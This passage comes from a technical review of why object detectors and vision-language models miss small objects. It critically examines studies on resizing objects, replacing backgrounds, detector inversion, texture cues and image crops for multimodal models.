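Shrinking an object removes detail, makes its size wrong for the scene, and makes the IoU test harder to pass. The 106 per cent rise combines all three effects.

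All five detectors missed slightly fewer objects when the objects were enlarged. If a wrong size were harmful in itself, enlarging should also have caused misses. The result agrees with the search experiment in rendered scenes, where three older detectors did no worse on giant objects. The simplest interpretation is that detectors do better when an object covers more pixels and worse when it covers fewer, whatever the rest of the scene looks like.

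However, the comparison is uneven, because an object shrunk by 75 per cent is a quarter of the right size for its scene, while one enlarged by 75 per cent is only 1.75 times the right size. Many real objects vary in size by that much, so even the strongest enlargement may not look wrong, unlike the giant objects in the search experiment.

The enlarged objects are also a selected group, because each had to have free space around it. This excludes most crowded scenes, and fewer than a third of the photographs qualified. The selected objects may have been easier to detect even at their original size. Shrinking the same 1,376 objects and reporting the result separately would make the comparison fairer.

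Like the detector test in the search experiment, this one lacks a version that resizes the whole scene along with the object. If a detector missed a shrunken cup in a full-size kitchen but found the same cup in a kitchen shrunk to match, it would likely have missed the first cup because its size didn't fit the scene. Without this control, the experiment cannot show how much of the rise comes from context.

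### Replacing the background

Replacing the background separates context from detail more cleanly, because the object keeps its size. Zlotnikov and colleagues used plain colours, gradients, soft random patterns and real scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of place. They chose only scenes in which a detector found no objects.

They gave each pair of object and place a compatibility score, called normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It compares how often the two occur together with how often they would do so by chance. To calculate it, they ran the open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World on about 1.8 million images from Places365. If *P*(*o*) is the share of images that contain object *o*, *P*(*p*) the share that show place *p*, and *P*(*o*, *p*) the share that do both, then

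NPMI(*o*, *p*) = log₂[*P*(*o*, *p*) / (*P*(*o*) × *P*(*p*))] / −log₂ *P*(*o*, *p*).

Suppose 1 in 32 images contains a cup, 1 in 256 shows a kitchen, and 1 in 1,024 shows a kitchen with a cup. By chance, 1 in 8,192 would show both, so the pair is eight times as common as expected. The top of the fraction is log₂ 8 = 3 and the bottom is log₂ 1,024 = 10, which gives a score of 0.3. The score is −1 for pairs that never occur together, 0 for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for pairs that always occur together. In the real data, pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

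The table shows the change in misses for four kinds of replacement. The first two rows cover every object in the photographs. The third covers one randomly chosen object per photograph, with the other objects left in place. The last covers 1,079 photographs that each contain a single labelled object from one of 30 classes chosen to exclude food and small accessories.

| New background | Deformable DETR | D-FINE | Faster R-CNN | RF-DETR | YOLO26 |
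|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | +6.5% | +10.8% | +42.6% | +9.2% | −2.7% |
| Soft random pattern | +24.2% | +36.8% | +67.1% | +22.9% | +10.8% |
| Real scene, other objects kept | +27.1% | +57.0% | +71.8% | +51.4% | +23.5% |
| Real scene, single object | +90.2% | +151.5% | +227.1% | +183.9% | +158.6% |

Lost detail can explain little of this, although blending trims and slightly blurs the object, which may matter for the smallest objects. Every detector missed more objects in front of another real scene than in front of a plain colour. The context explanation predicts this pattern, since a plain background removes helpful context without adding misleading context. A busier background may also make an object harder to pick out, whatever the background shows, and random patterns caused more misses than plain colours.

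The effect was much larger in photographs with a single object. This may be because the objects left in the picture in the third row still provided useful context. But single objects are probably also easier to detect in the original photographs, and when a detector starts with fewer misses, the same number of extra misses is a larger percentage increase.

The size of the effect also depends on how the backgrounds are sampled and averaged. The figures in the last row give equal weight to equal stretches of the NPMI scale, including the ends, where there is little data. When Zlotnikov and colleagues instead ordered the backgrounds by a meaningless score based on the spelling of the class and place names, misses rose by 40 to 126 per cent. With a score based on raw co-occurrence counts, the change ranged from −15 to +23 per cent, and three detectors missed fewer objects than before. The range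 of 90 to 227 per cent therefore applies to one way of averaging and should not be read as the typical effect of a new background.

To check whether editing traces affected the results, they repeated the single-object test with five kinds of blending, from raw pasting with hard edges to heavy smoothing and brightness correction. The number of misses varied, but it changed with compatibility in roughly the same way under each kind of blending, so pasted edges are unlikely to have created that relation. The study did not test objects cut out and pasted back into their own backgrounds, so the total effect of pasting remains uncertain.

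None of these tests isolates an object's size relative to the scene. NPMI is based only on whether an object and a place occur together. A person 200 pixels high may look normal on a nearby path and gigantic beside a distant house, even if both scenes have the same score. Such size mismatches may cause some of the misses, but the study does not measure the mismatches.

### Whether a candidate box exists

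To find out whether the missed objects had no box or only a low-scoring one, Zlotnikov and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.01 and checked whether any box overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. For objects that had such a box both before and after the edit, they also compared the two scores. The table gives averages over the five detectors.

| Edit | Objects with a candidate box | Score, where a box remains |
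|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | −7.7% | −1.2% |
| Enlarging | −0.2% | −0.2% |
| Rotating | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Moving | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| Plain colour | −2.8% | −3.0% |
| Real scene, least compatible fifth | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Real scene, middle fifth | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Real scene, most compatible fifth | −9.9% | −0.6% |

Shrinking objects or replacing their scene with an incompatible one reduced the number of boxes much more than it lowered scores. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the missed objects but left a considerable gap. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that a change of context mainly prevents detectors from forming candidates.

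The test does not fully support this conclusion, because it uses only the boxes in the detector's output. Faster R-CNN may propose a good box that its classifier then scores below 0.01, and the test would treat that box as if it had never been proposed. Miller and colleagues found that such rejections were much more common in ordinary photographs than missing proposals. Either a rejected proposal or a missing one could produce the results in the table. The comparison of scores also leaves out every object that had no box after the edit, so it covers only the objects whose detection was least affected.

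Rotation does not fit the conclusion well. It nearly doubled the misses but reduced the number of objects with a box by only 1.6 per cent. Many rotated objects may have kept a box with a low score or the wrong class, since the definition of a candidate does not mention class. The figures may also include every object in the photograph, in which case the unedited ones would hide much of the change. The paper states that the background results cover only the chosen object, but it does not state this for the other edits.

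The total number of boxes is also weaker evidence than it seems. It fell by 31 to 44 per cent when real scenes replaced the backgrounds of single objects, which Zlotnikov and colleagues cite as a sign that detectors were suppressing predictions. But they deliberately chose scenes without detectable objects, while the original backgrounds could contain unlabelled ones. Some boxes would therefore have disappeared even if the detectors had handled the new context perfectly.

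After shrinking, small objects lost 12.6 per cent of their candidate boxes, compared with 7.7 per cent for all objects, which fits the lost-detail explanation. The gap was wider with the soft random patterns, where small objects lost 22.0 per cent and all objects lost 8.4 per cent. Those patterns did not shrink anything, so small objects seem to depend more on their background, as several of the earlier studies predicted.

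### Best results in moderately compatible scenes

Detectors did best when the object and the new scene occurred together about as often as chance would predict. They did worst in the least compatible scenes but also lost some accuracy in the most compatible ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a detector learns specific details of familiar settings, such as the lighting or an object's usual size, and that a pasted object doesn't match them.

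They then looked for the same pattern in unedited photographs. A scene classifier assigned each COCO photograph to a kind of place, which gave 36,335 objects a compatibility score. They divided these objects into five groups of equal size. All five detectors had their highest AP in the middle group.

| Compared with the middle fifth | AP | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Least compatible fifth | 23 to 35% lower | 29 to 66% higher |
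| Most compatible fifth | 6 to 14% lower | 8 to 23% higher |

The check shows that the peak doesn't depend on pasting. It also undermines the proposed reason for the decline at the compatible end, because an unedited object in its usual setting has the right lighting and size. The decline is more likely due to a difference between the groups. Highly compatible pairs could include many books in libraries or utensils in kitchens, which tend to be small and crowded. The comparison doesn't match the groups by class or object size, so it can't rule this out.

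In a second study, *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked at the other objects in a photograph instead of the setting. They calculated NPMI for pairs of COCO classes, such as toaster and microwave, then compared photographs of objects with their most typical companions and with their least typical ones. Three kinds of detector scored 5.4 to 9.5 AP points lower with the least typical companions.

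This agrees with the unedited photographs, where the least compatible objects were also the hardest to detect. It doesn't test the peak, because the main comparison uses only the top and bottom fifths of companions. If more typical companions always helped, the gap between the top and bottom tenths should be larger than the gap between the top and bottom fifths. For a detector with standard training, it was smaller, at 4.9 points compared with 9.2. Both comparisons rely on a few hundred photographs, so this may be chance.

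Gairola and colleagues also used an image generator to create 5,523 complete scenes, which contain no pasted edges. On these, the same detector scored 88.2 when objects appeared with typical companion objects and 81.9 when they appeared with unusual ones. The gap between typical and unusual scenes was about 3 points when an object was alone and only the background varied, and about 8 points when it had two or more companions. Editing traces cannot explain this, but the generator might draw unusual combinations less well.

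In an early version of the scenes, people named the main object in 98.3 per cent of the scenes where it was alone and in 97.3 per cent of those where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO. An image classifier dropped from 98.0 to 67.0 per cent on the same scenes. The drawings were evidently clear enough for people to recognise the objects, but the model tested was a classifier that names everything in the picture, not a detector.

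One result goes against the idea that context matters most for detecting small objects. In a separate set of generated scenes where the main object was small, each detector version's score differed by at most 2.2 points between scenes with typical companion objects and scenes with unusual ones. The instructions for generating the scenes called for every object to be fully visible and the scene uncluttered, so these objects may have been easier to recognize than small objects in photographs.

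### Training on edited images

If detectors miss objects in unusual surroundings because such examples are rare in their training data, adding more should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26 on COCO with about 11,000 extra edited images, roughly 9 per cent of the training set. Each retrained version used one kind of edit. The table shows the results on 990 unedited photographs kept out of training.

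| Extra training images | AP | Missed objects | Change in number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 122 | – |
| Background replaced | 89.9 | 100 | +36.1% |
| Shrunk object | 90.3 | 96 | +22.3% |
| Enlarged object | 88.8 | 111 | +26.1% |
| Rotated object | 89.9 | 100 | +29.2% |
| Moved object | 90.0 | 99 | +23.3% |

The five versions missed 8.9 to 21.1 per cent fewer objects than the detector without extra images. Zlotnikov and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures come largely from the training data. But a sixth version, trained with random patterns as backgrounds, missed the fewest objects (95), which makes the benefit less likely to depend on learning about particular scenes.

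The number of boxes the detectors output also rises by far more than the 11 to 26 additional finds could explain. Some of the other new boxes may be correct detections of other objects, but some may be false alarms, which the study does not count here. Lowering the original detector's confidence threshold would also produce more boxes and fewer misses. AP would normally reflect any added false alarms, but in every version AP (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the number of misses per photograph add up to exactly 1. AP therefore adds no information beyond the number of misses and is apparently unaffected by false alarms.

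On edited test images, the detector initially kept 81.5 per cent of its AP when objects were shrunk. Extra training with shrunken objects raised this to 93.5 per cent, while extra training with new backgrounds raised it only to 84.9. Since training with shrunken objects recovered most of the loss, the loss can't all come from detail that is no longer in the image. However, the training images had the same kind of editing traces as the test images, and Dwibedi and colleagues showed that a detector can learn to use such traces.

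Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that training with new backgrounds improved performance on the other kinds of edit by 11.3 points. But they compared an average over four kinds of edit with the original detector's average over five, including background replacement, which has by far the lowest score. Over the same four edits, the improvement is less than 1 point.

Gairola and colleagues pasted objects into the training images more selectively, choosing classes that rarely or never appear with the main object. In the generated scenes, the gap between the detector's scores for objects with typical and unusual companions shrank from 6.3 points to 1.0. But ordinary pasting, without regard to companions, reduced the gap to 1.7, so most of the benefit came from training on more varied combinations of objects.

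An earlier paper, *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets* (2018), had recommended the opposite. It used a network to find places where a pasted object would fit its surroundings, and reported that this was key to good results. It tested detectors on ordinary photographs, and its largest gains came when there were few labelled examples. Plausible positions may be better for teaching a detector what surroundings objects usually have, and unusual positions for teaching it to recognise objects without relying on those surroundings.

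The method of Gairola and colleagues barely narrowed the gap on real COCO photographs, from 9.2 to 8.8 points. The training almost removed the detector's dependence on typical companions in generated scenes, so if that dependence were the main cause of the gap in photographs, the gap should have narrowed more. Photographs with unusual companions may be harder for other reasons, such as smaller or partly hidden objects.

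## Which visual cues detectors use for small and large objects

A detector may recognize an object by its outline, parts, texture or surroundings. If the cues it uses depend on the object's size, a change that makes it miss small objects may have little effect on its detection of large ones. To look for these cues, Cao and Johnson (2021), in *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, chose a set of boxes and class names, then generated an image in which the detector reported those objects.

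### Generating an image from a chosen result

The method, called inversion, adjusts the pixels of an image and leaves the trained network unchanged. This is fairly simple with an image classifier, because one can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a class score. It is harder with a detector, because the last steps discard boxes with low scores and suppress duplicates. These are all-or-nothing decisions, so one cannot use them to calculate which small change to a pixel would help.

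Cao and Johnson solved this by setting a target for the network's raw output, before these last steps. Let *I* be the image, *Φ*(*I*) the raw boxes and scores, *f* the filtering that follows, *L* the chosen set of objects and *Z* the target for the raw output. For a one-stage detector, the method looks for the *I* and *Z* that minimize

*λd*(*Z*, *Φ*(*I*)) + *R*(*I*), on condition that *f*(*Z*) = *L*.

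Here *d* measures how far the raw output is from its target, *λ* sets the weight of this difference, and *R* penalizes noisy images.

Suppose the chosen result is a single dog. In the current image, box A is closest to the right position but scores only 0.1 for "dog", box B scores 0.6 for "cat", and box C scores almost nothing. In the target, A becomes a dog at the exact position, B becomes background, and C stays unchanged because the filtering would remove it anyway. The method then adjusts the pixels slightly to bring the raw output closer to this target, sets a new target, and repeats these steps 1,000 times.

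Cao and Johnson inverted four detectors to generate images from 1,000 sets of COCO labels. Each detector scored above 91 AP on the images made with it, but lower on those made with other detectors. For example, RetinaNet scored 74.6 on images made with Faster R-CNN, and Faster R-CNN scored 59.4 on images made with RetinaNet. The images therefore contain some cues that the detectors share and others that work mainly for one detector.

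### What appears at each size

To study single objects, Cao and Johnson raised the score for one class at one anchor and left the rest of the image unconstrained. They did this at five anchor sizes with Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

| Anchor size (pixels) | What appears in the image |
|---|---|
| 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 | A clear overall shape in typical surroundings, such as a dog near people or a car on a road |
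| 128 × 128 | A clear structure, such as a dog with a face and legs, and some surroundings |
| 256 × 256 and 512 × 512 | Disconnected parts and textures, with few coherent surroundings |

The surroundings appeared even though the procedure did not require them. To count the surrounding objects, Cao and Johnson generated 1,000 images per class from different random starting points and ran the detector on them. It found people in over 20 per cent of the images made for beds, but rarely found beds in those made for people. Surfboards tended to appear below people, and umbrellas above them.

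These counts used one fixed anchor, so they do not show whether surroundings appear more often with small objects. The evidence for a change with object size comes from example images. Large anchors also leave less room for surroundings, which could explain part of the difference.

The feature pyramid could plausibly cause detectors to use different cues for small and large objects. It adds coarse feature maps to the fine maps used for small objects, and each coarse cell can draw on an area hundreds of pixels wide. Nearly all of that area is background around a 32-pixel dog, but a 512-pixel dog may fill it. The features for the small dog would then describe its surroundings as well as its shape, while those for the large dog would mostly describe parts of its body.

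### Replacing an object's texture

Cao and Johnson tested the role of texture with style transfer, a technique that repaints a picture with different textures while roughly keeping its outlines. They repainted each labelled object in COCO's validation images and left the background unchanged. They then measured how much this changed the detector's probability for the object and the IoU between the detector's box and the labelled box.

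The probability fell for objects of every size, but much more for large ones. The IoU rose slightly, perhaps because the repainting sharpened the edges. Cao and Johnson conclude that detectors rely more on texture for large objects, and that texture matters more for classifying an object than for placing its box. A large object with an unusual texture could therefore get a well-placed box with a low score, which Miller and colleagues would count as confusion with background.

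The results appear only as curves, without printed values, and two things weaken the comparison between sizes. Small objects usually start with lower probabilities, which cannot fall as far. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 is larger than a fall from 0.4 to 0.2, although both halve the detector's confidence. Small objects also have too few pixels to show much texture, so repainting them removes less information.

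Style transfer has other problems. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize a well-known 2018 experiment that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another and found that convolutional networks tended to classify the images by texture. They object that the added textures also contained colours and pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. Cao and Johnson avoided the second problem by repainting only the object, but the first may still apply.

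Burgert and colleagues instead disrupted one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs. They smoothed away fine texture, or cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shapes, such as an eye or a wheel.

A ResNet-50 classifier with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when images lost their fine texture. It kept 83 per cent when images were shuffled in larger pieces, but only 28 per cent when they were shuffled in smaller pieces. With smaller pieces, a ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62 per cent and people kept 76 per cent. Cao and Johnson's detectors also have ResNet-50 backbones, so they may recognize large objects more by the shapes of their parts than by texture. However, shuffling smaller pieces also creates more false edges, and the study did not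 compare object sizes.

### Detectors with different access to context

Some detectors cannot use an object's surroundings. *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2022) compared three designs. R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, cuts each candidate region out of the image before the network processes it, so the network receives nothing from outside the box. Faster R-CNN cuts regions out of the feature map, whose cells already contain some information from outside the box. YOLO does not cut out regions, so it can use the whole image.

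The experiment tested small versions of the three designs on images divided into quarters. The top left quarter always contained a pullover or a shirt, which the network had to identify. The other three were black or contained other items, such as bags and sandals. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five training runs.

| Other three quarters | Cut from image | Cut from feature map | No cutting |
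|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random items | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Usual items for the class, 75% of the time | 87.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| Usual items for the class, always | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Always usual in training, swapped in the test | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The two designs with access to context did better when the context was reliable and failed almost completely when it was swapped. In the last row, the items around a shirt in the test had always surrounded a pullover in training. This case is extreme because the surroundings alone were enough to classify every training image correctly, so training did little to teach the networks the difference between a shirt and a pullover. The surroundings in photographs are never this predictable.

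Very little context was enough to cause the failure. With ordinary 2 × 2 pooling, each cell in the small networks' last feature map would draw on only about 10 × 10 pixels. The features cut out for the top left quarter could then include at most a narrow strip of the neighbouring quarters, but accuracy still fell to 1.8 per cent.

Kayhan and van Gemert also tested full-size detectors on COCO photographs. They blacked out everything outside an object's box, then restored the surroundings step by step. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 did best with 100 pixels restored on each side, classifying 90.2 and 87 per cent of objects correctly. About three quarters of the classes did better with some of the surroundings than with all of them.

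The classes that depended most on context are often small in photographs. Without context, Faster R-CNN's accuracy fell by 61 per cent for bottles, and YOLOv3's fell by more than 65 per cent for baseball gloves, handbags and books. YOLOv3 was more accurate without context for cats, beds and giraffes, which tend to look larger. This fits the pattern in the inverted images, but Kayhan and van Gemert did not analyse object size, and these are only the most extreme classes.

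They then blacked out the object instead and kept its surroundings. YOLOv3 was 4.7 per cent more accurate with only the surroundings than with only the object. However, the black box still showed the object's position, size and proportions, and it may sometimes have looked like an object itself. YOLOv3 recognized television screens 3.5 per cent better when they were blacked out, perhaps because a black rectangle looks like a switched-off screen.

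### The influence of particular objects in the scene

Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, propose a way to measure how much one kind of object helps a detector find another. They trained YOLOv8 to find six kinds of emergency vehicle, then compared its accuracy on photographs with and without certain other objects. Each test set had 43 photographs and the same mix of vehicles.

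| Test photographs | Vehicles | Found correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary selection | 54 | 34 | 63.0% |
| All with people | 45 | 25 | 55.6% |
| All with buildings | 48 | 40 | 83.3% |
| All with people and buildings | 58 | 38 | 65.5% |

Vonder Haar and colleagues conclude that buildings contributed strongly to correct detections. Their method requires no access to the network's internal workings, but it compares different photographs instead of edited versions of the same ones, so the vehicles in front of buildings may have been larger or less hidden. However, accuracy on photographs with both people and buildings was hardly higher than in the ordinary selection.

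The samples are also small. A simple test of the difference between 34 of 54 and 40 of 48 gives a *p* of about 0.02, which is not quite significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Removing the buildings from the same photographs would be a better test, and grouping the vehicles by size would show whether detecting small ones depended more on buildings.

### Sufficient and necessary cues

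An inverted image shows that a combination of cues is enough for a detection, but not that the detector needs every one of those cues or uses the same ones in ordinary photographs. For example, a road under a generated car may raise the car's score slightly, even if the detector would find a real car without a road.

Removing a cue tests whether the detector needs it, but adding cues can give a different answer about which ones matter for the same detection. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) used both methods on image patches to explain how DETR detected a surfboard. When patches were added, those that contributed most to the detection included both the surfboard and the sea around it. When patches were deleted, the method identified only the surfboard. The sea apparently supported the detection when part of the surfboard was missing, but mattered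 less when the whole surfboard was visible.

Tests that remove a visual cue are hard to interpret because something has to replace the cue. The replacement, such as a black background, a new texture or a shuffled part, may itself mislead the detector. Any fall in accuracy would then reflect both the loss of the cue and the effect of its replacement.

### Evidence from transformers

Cao and Johnson tested detectors with convolutional backbones, and nobody appears to have repeated their comparison of cues by size on transformer detectors. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) reports that YOLOS, a detector built almost entirely from a transformer, has an AP of 16 on small objects and 61.2 on large ones. It attributes the weakness on small objects to a lack of local processing, but these scores do not show which cues the detector uses.

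The closest recent evidence comes from tests of backbones. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) tested nine transformers and one convolutional network on about 3,200 objects from COCO. For each object, they averaged the backbone's features over the area inside the object's outline, found the closest match among about 845,000 other objects, and checked whether it had the same class. They did this once with the full photograph and once with everything outside the object replaced by grey. The table shows how much of its full-photograph accuracy each backbone kept with the grey background.

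| Backbone | Smallest third | Middle third | Largest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 30% | 67% | 98% |
| DINOv3-L | 20% | 51% | 93% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 24% | 61% | 92% |
| Average of all ten | 20% | 42% | 80% |

Both versions contain the same object pixels, so lost detail alone cannot explain the difference between them. The result is relevant to current detectors because RF-DETR uses a backbone from the DINOv2 family. But building a detector involves training the backbone further and adding other components, which could make the detector more or less dependent on context.

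Some of the loss may come from the grey filling. Objects that the backbones no longer matched correctly tended to resemble objects on plain backgrounds, and a third of the new errors were matches with kites, which usually appear against the sky. In a test on another dataset, Meivar and Avidan pasted objects into random real scenes, and accuracy also fell for all ten backbones, so the grey filling cannot be the only cause.

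*Lost in Context* (2024), a study of object recognition, instead found that context's share of the contribution to a network's answer did not vary significantly with object size. It measured this share with attribution maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes. The two results are compatible if context contributes a similar share at every size but only small objects become unrecognizable without it.

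The images reconstructed from DETR in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* suggest that a transformer detector also learns which objects tend to appear together. In one photograph, a man wears a tie but no suit, yet he appears to wear a suit in the images reconstructed from DETR's later stages. However, the networks that reconstruct the images were also trained on COCO, so the suit may come from them rather than from DETR.

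### Different reasons for missing small and large objects

The evidence that recognizing small objects depends more on context is fairly strong, because it comes from several methods and kinds of network. For example, *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) found that restoring the full scene multiplied a network's accuracy by 2.5 for the smallest objects and by only 1.05 for the largest. The evidence that detectors depend more on texture for large objects is weaker, because it comes mainly from one style-transfer experiment.

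If both patterns hold, one detector can miss small and large objects for different reasons. A small object shows less detail, so the detector relies more on the surroundings and is more easily misled by them. For example, it may miss a distant cup on a lawn even though it would find the same cup on a table, or a larger cup on the lawn.

When a detector misses a large object, the more likely cause is an unfamiliar surface or unfamiliar parts, as with a bus covered in a painted forest or an aeroplane seen from directly below. If so, training on more varied backgrounds would help mainly with small objects, and training on more varied textures and viewpoints would help mainly with large ones.

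Researchers could test whether detectors rely more on background for small objects and more on texture for large ones by photographing the same objects from several distances, then replacing the texture, the background or both in each photograph. If detectors do use different cues in this way, the share of detections lost should rise with distance when the background is replaced and fall with distance when the texture is replaced. If both changes caused similar losses at every distance, different cues would not explain why detectors miss small and large objects.

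## Why vision-language models miss small objects

Vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which take images and text and answer in text, also miss small objects. Some of the explanations are easier to test on these models, because an experimenter can ask about any detail and include a close-up of it in the same request.

### How an image becomes tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vision-language model also has an image encoder, usually a transformer, which divides the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts these lists into image tokens, which the language model processes together with the tokens of the question.

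An image token resembles a cell of a detector's feature map. Most companies limit the number of tokens per image, so a large photograph has to be shrunk before it reaches the model. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) lists the limits of several services. Earlier Claude models accepted 1,568 tokens per image and newer ones accept 4,784, with each token covering 28 × 28 pixels. The table uses the example of a cup 80 pixels wide and high in a 4,000 × 3,000 pixel photograph.

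| | Earlier limit | Newer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Image the model receives | 1,270 × 952 | 2,212 × 1,659 |
| Width of the cup in pixels | 25 | 44 |
| Width of the cup in tokens | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Area of the cup in tokens | 0.8 | 2.5 |

Tripling the number of tokens in an image makes a cup span only about 1.7 times as many tokens across, because the extra tokens are spread over the image's full height and width. An object smaller than the area covered by one token is not necessarily lost, just as an object smaller than one cell of a coarse feature map is not necessarily lost.

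Most of the tests below ask a vision-language model questions about an object, whereas a detector lists every object it finds. They therefore measure the percentage of correct answers, which is not comparable with AP. A question such as "What colour is the cup?" already reveals that there is a cup, and the model may guess the colour from the rest of the picture. A wrong answer can mean that the model failed to find the cup, failed to make out its colour or misunderstood the question.

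### Adding a close-up

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested five models on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They sorted 4,370 questions by how much of the image the box around the answer fills: under 0.5 per cent (small), 0.5 to 5 per cent (medium) or over 5 per cent (large).

They then cut out the smallest square containing the box, enlarged it to the model's input resolution, and gave the model both the original photograph and the crop with the same question. The table gives accuracy without and with the crop.

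| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 19.6 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 → 69.6 | 30.6 → 61.6 | 45.3 → 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 47.7 → 65.4 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 65.1 → 75.5 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 72.8 → 81.3 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

Without the crops, all five models did worse on small text than on large text. This gap can't be due only to harder questions about small text, because the crops raised accuracy on the same questions, and raised it most where the text was small. Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors.

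When given the crops, four of the five models did better on small text than on large text. The questions about large text may therefore be harder for reasons other than size. If so, the original gap understates the effect of size.

A crop enlarges the text, but it also shows the model where the answer is and contains fewer distracting objects. Both of these differences could affect accuracy. In an earlier study, *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that small size and poor image quality each lowered accuracy independently, as did an object's position and the presence of distractors.

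### Failing to find an object or to make out its detail

Zhang and colleagues used attention weights to test whether the models were failing to locate the text. In a transformer, these weights determine how much each token contributes to the next step of the calculation. They measured the weight on each image patch as the model began its answer. Some patches get a high weight whatever the question is, so they divided each patch's weight by the weight it got when the model was asked for a general description of the image.

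They then divided the total attention inside the correct box by the average for all boxes of the same size. A ratio of 1 would mean the model gave the correct place no special weight. In the four models they could examine, the ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. They conclude that the models attend to the right place but cannot make out the detail.

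This resembles Miller and colleagues' finding that detectors often had a well-placed box for an object they missed. However, the ratios are averages over text of all sizes, so they may hide cases where a model failed to locate the smallest text. A high attention weight on a region also does not prove that the model used the information in it.

If a model already gives more weight to the right region, a program can use those weights to choose a crop automatically. Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, which they call ViCrop:

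- The relative attention method uses the weights described above.
- The gradient-weighted method multiplies each attention weight by a measure of how strongly it affects the model's answer.
- The input gradient method leaves out attention and measures how strongly each pixel affects the answer.

Each method produces a map of important regions. The program slides windows of several sizes over the map and finds the position with the highest total importance for each size. It then picks the window whose total differs most from those at neighbouring positions, enlarges that part of the photograph and adds it to the original.

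The three methods raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8 per cent to 55.2, 56.1 and 51.7 per cent. Cropping around the true answer would give about 64 per cent across the three size groups combined, so the best automatic method achieved about half of the possible gain. Relative attention also raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points on three sets of questions about mostly large objects.

The gain was larger on V\*Bench, a set of questions about small objects in high-resolution photographs. Relative attention raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 42.4 to 62.3 per cent when the program first divided each photograph into blocks and computed the attention for each block separately, but only to 47.6 per cent without this step. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every image to 336 × 336 pixels, which can erase a small object completely and leave the model with nothing to locate. Lost detail can therefore cause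 both kinds of failure.

### Enlarging the object or removing its background

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiDe* that crops help mainly by removing the background. When they enlarged whole V\*Bench photographs without cropping them, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 showed no stable gain in accuracy, and accuracy sometimes fell on questions about several objects. When they kept the resolution the same and gradually masked everything outside the relevant objects, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose steadily. Trimming the blank areas raised it further, and adding more blank space lowered it.

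The results suggest that irrelevant tokens interfere with the answer even when they contain nothing. But the masks were based on the objects' true positions, so they also revealed those positions to the model. The photographs in V\*Bench are already high-resolution, and both models can process large images in detail, so many objects may have had enough tokens from the start. Ordinary detectors, by contrast, did find more small objects in enlarged test images.

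Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separate the effects of a crop more finely. They collected 567 questions that three models answered wrongly at first but correctly after zooming in. For the second look, the model received one of four versions of the relevant region:

- the image tokens it already had for the region
- the same pixels, encoded again at the same density
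- the same pixels, enlarged so that they covered more tokens
- the region at its original resolution.

A change to the object's region, such as cropping or enlarging it, counts as the remedy only if the same change to a random region of equal size does not also correct the answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL could name an object's colour, purple, only after the same pixels had been enlarged to eight times their original width and height. Cropping without enlargement did not help, so removing the background was not enough. Enlargement added no detail, so the original pixels already contained the answer, and the model needed more tokens to use it.

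A crop can also leave out information that the question requires. A close-up of a dog, for example, doesn't show whether the dog is to the left of a bicycle. Zhang and colleagues report that their methods help least with questions about counting and about relations between objects, because the methods select only one region. Liu and colleagues found that ViCrop raised InternVL3's accuracy on questions about an object's attributes from 81.7 to 88.7 per cent, but lowered it from 78.9 to 75.0 per cent on questions about where objects are relative to each other. The model still had the whole photograph, so the extra crop must have caused it to get some questions wrong.

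Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by cutting out all the relevant regions and putting them together in their original arrangement. Accuracy on the questions about position then rose to 90.8 per cent.

### Too few tokens and too much to report

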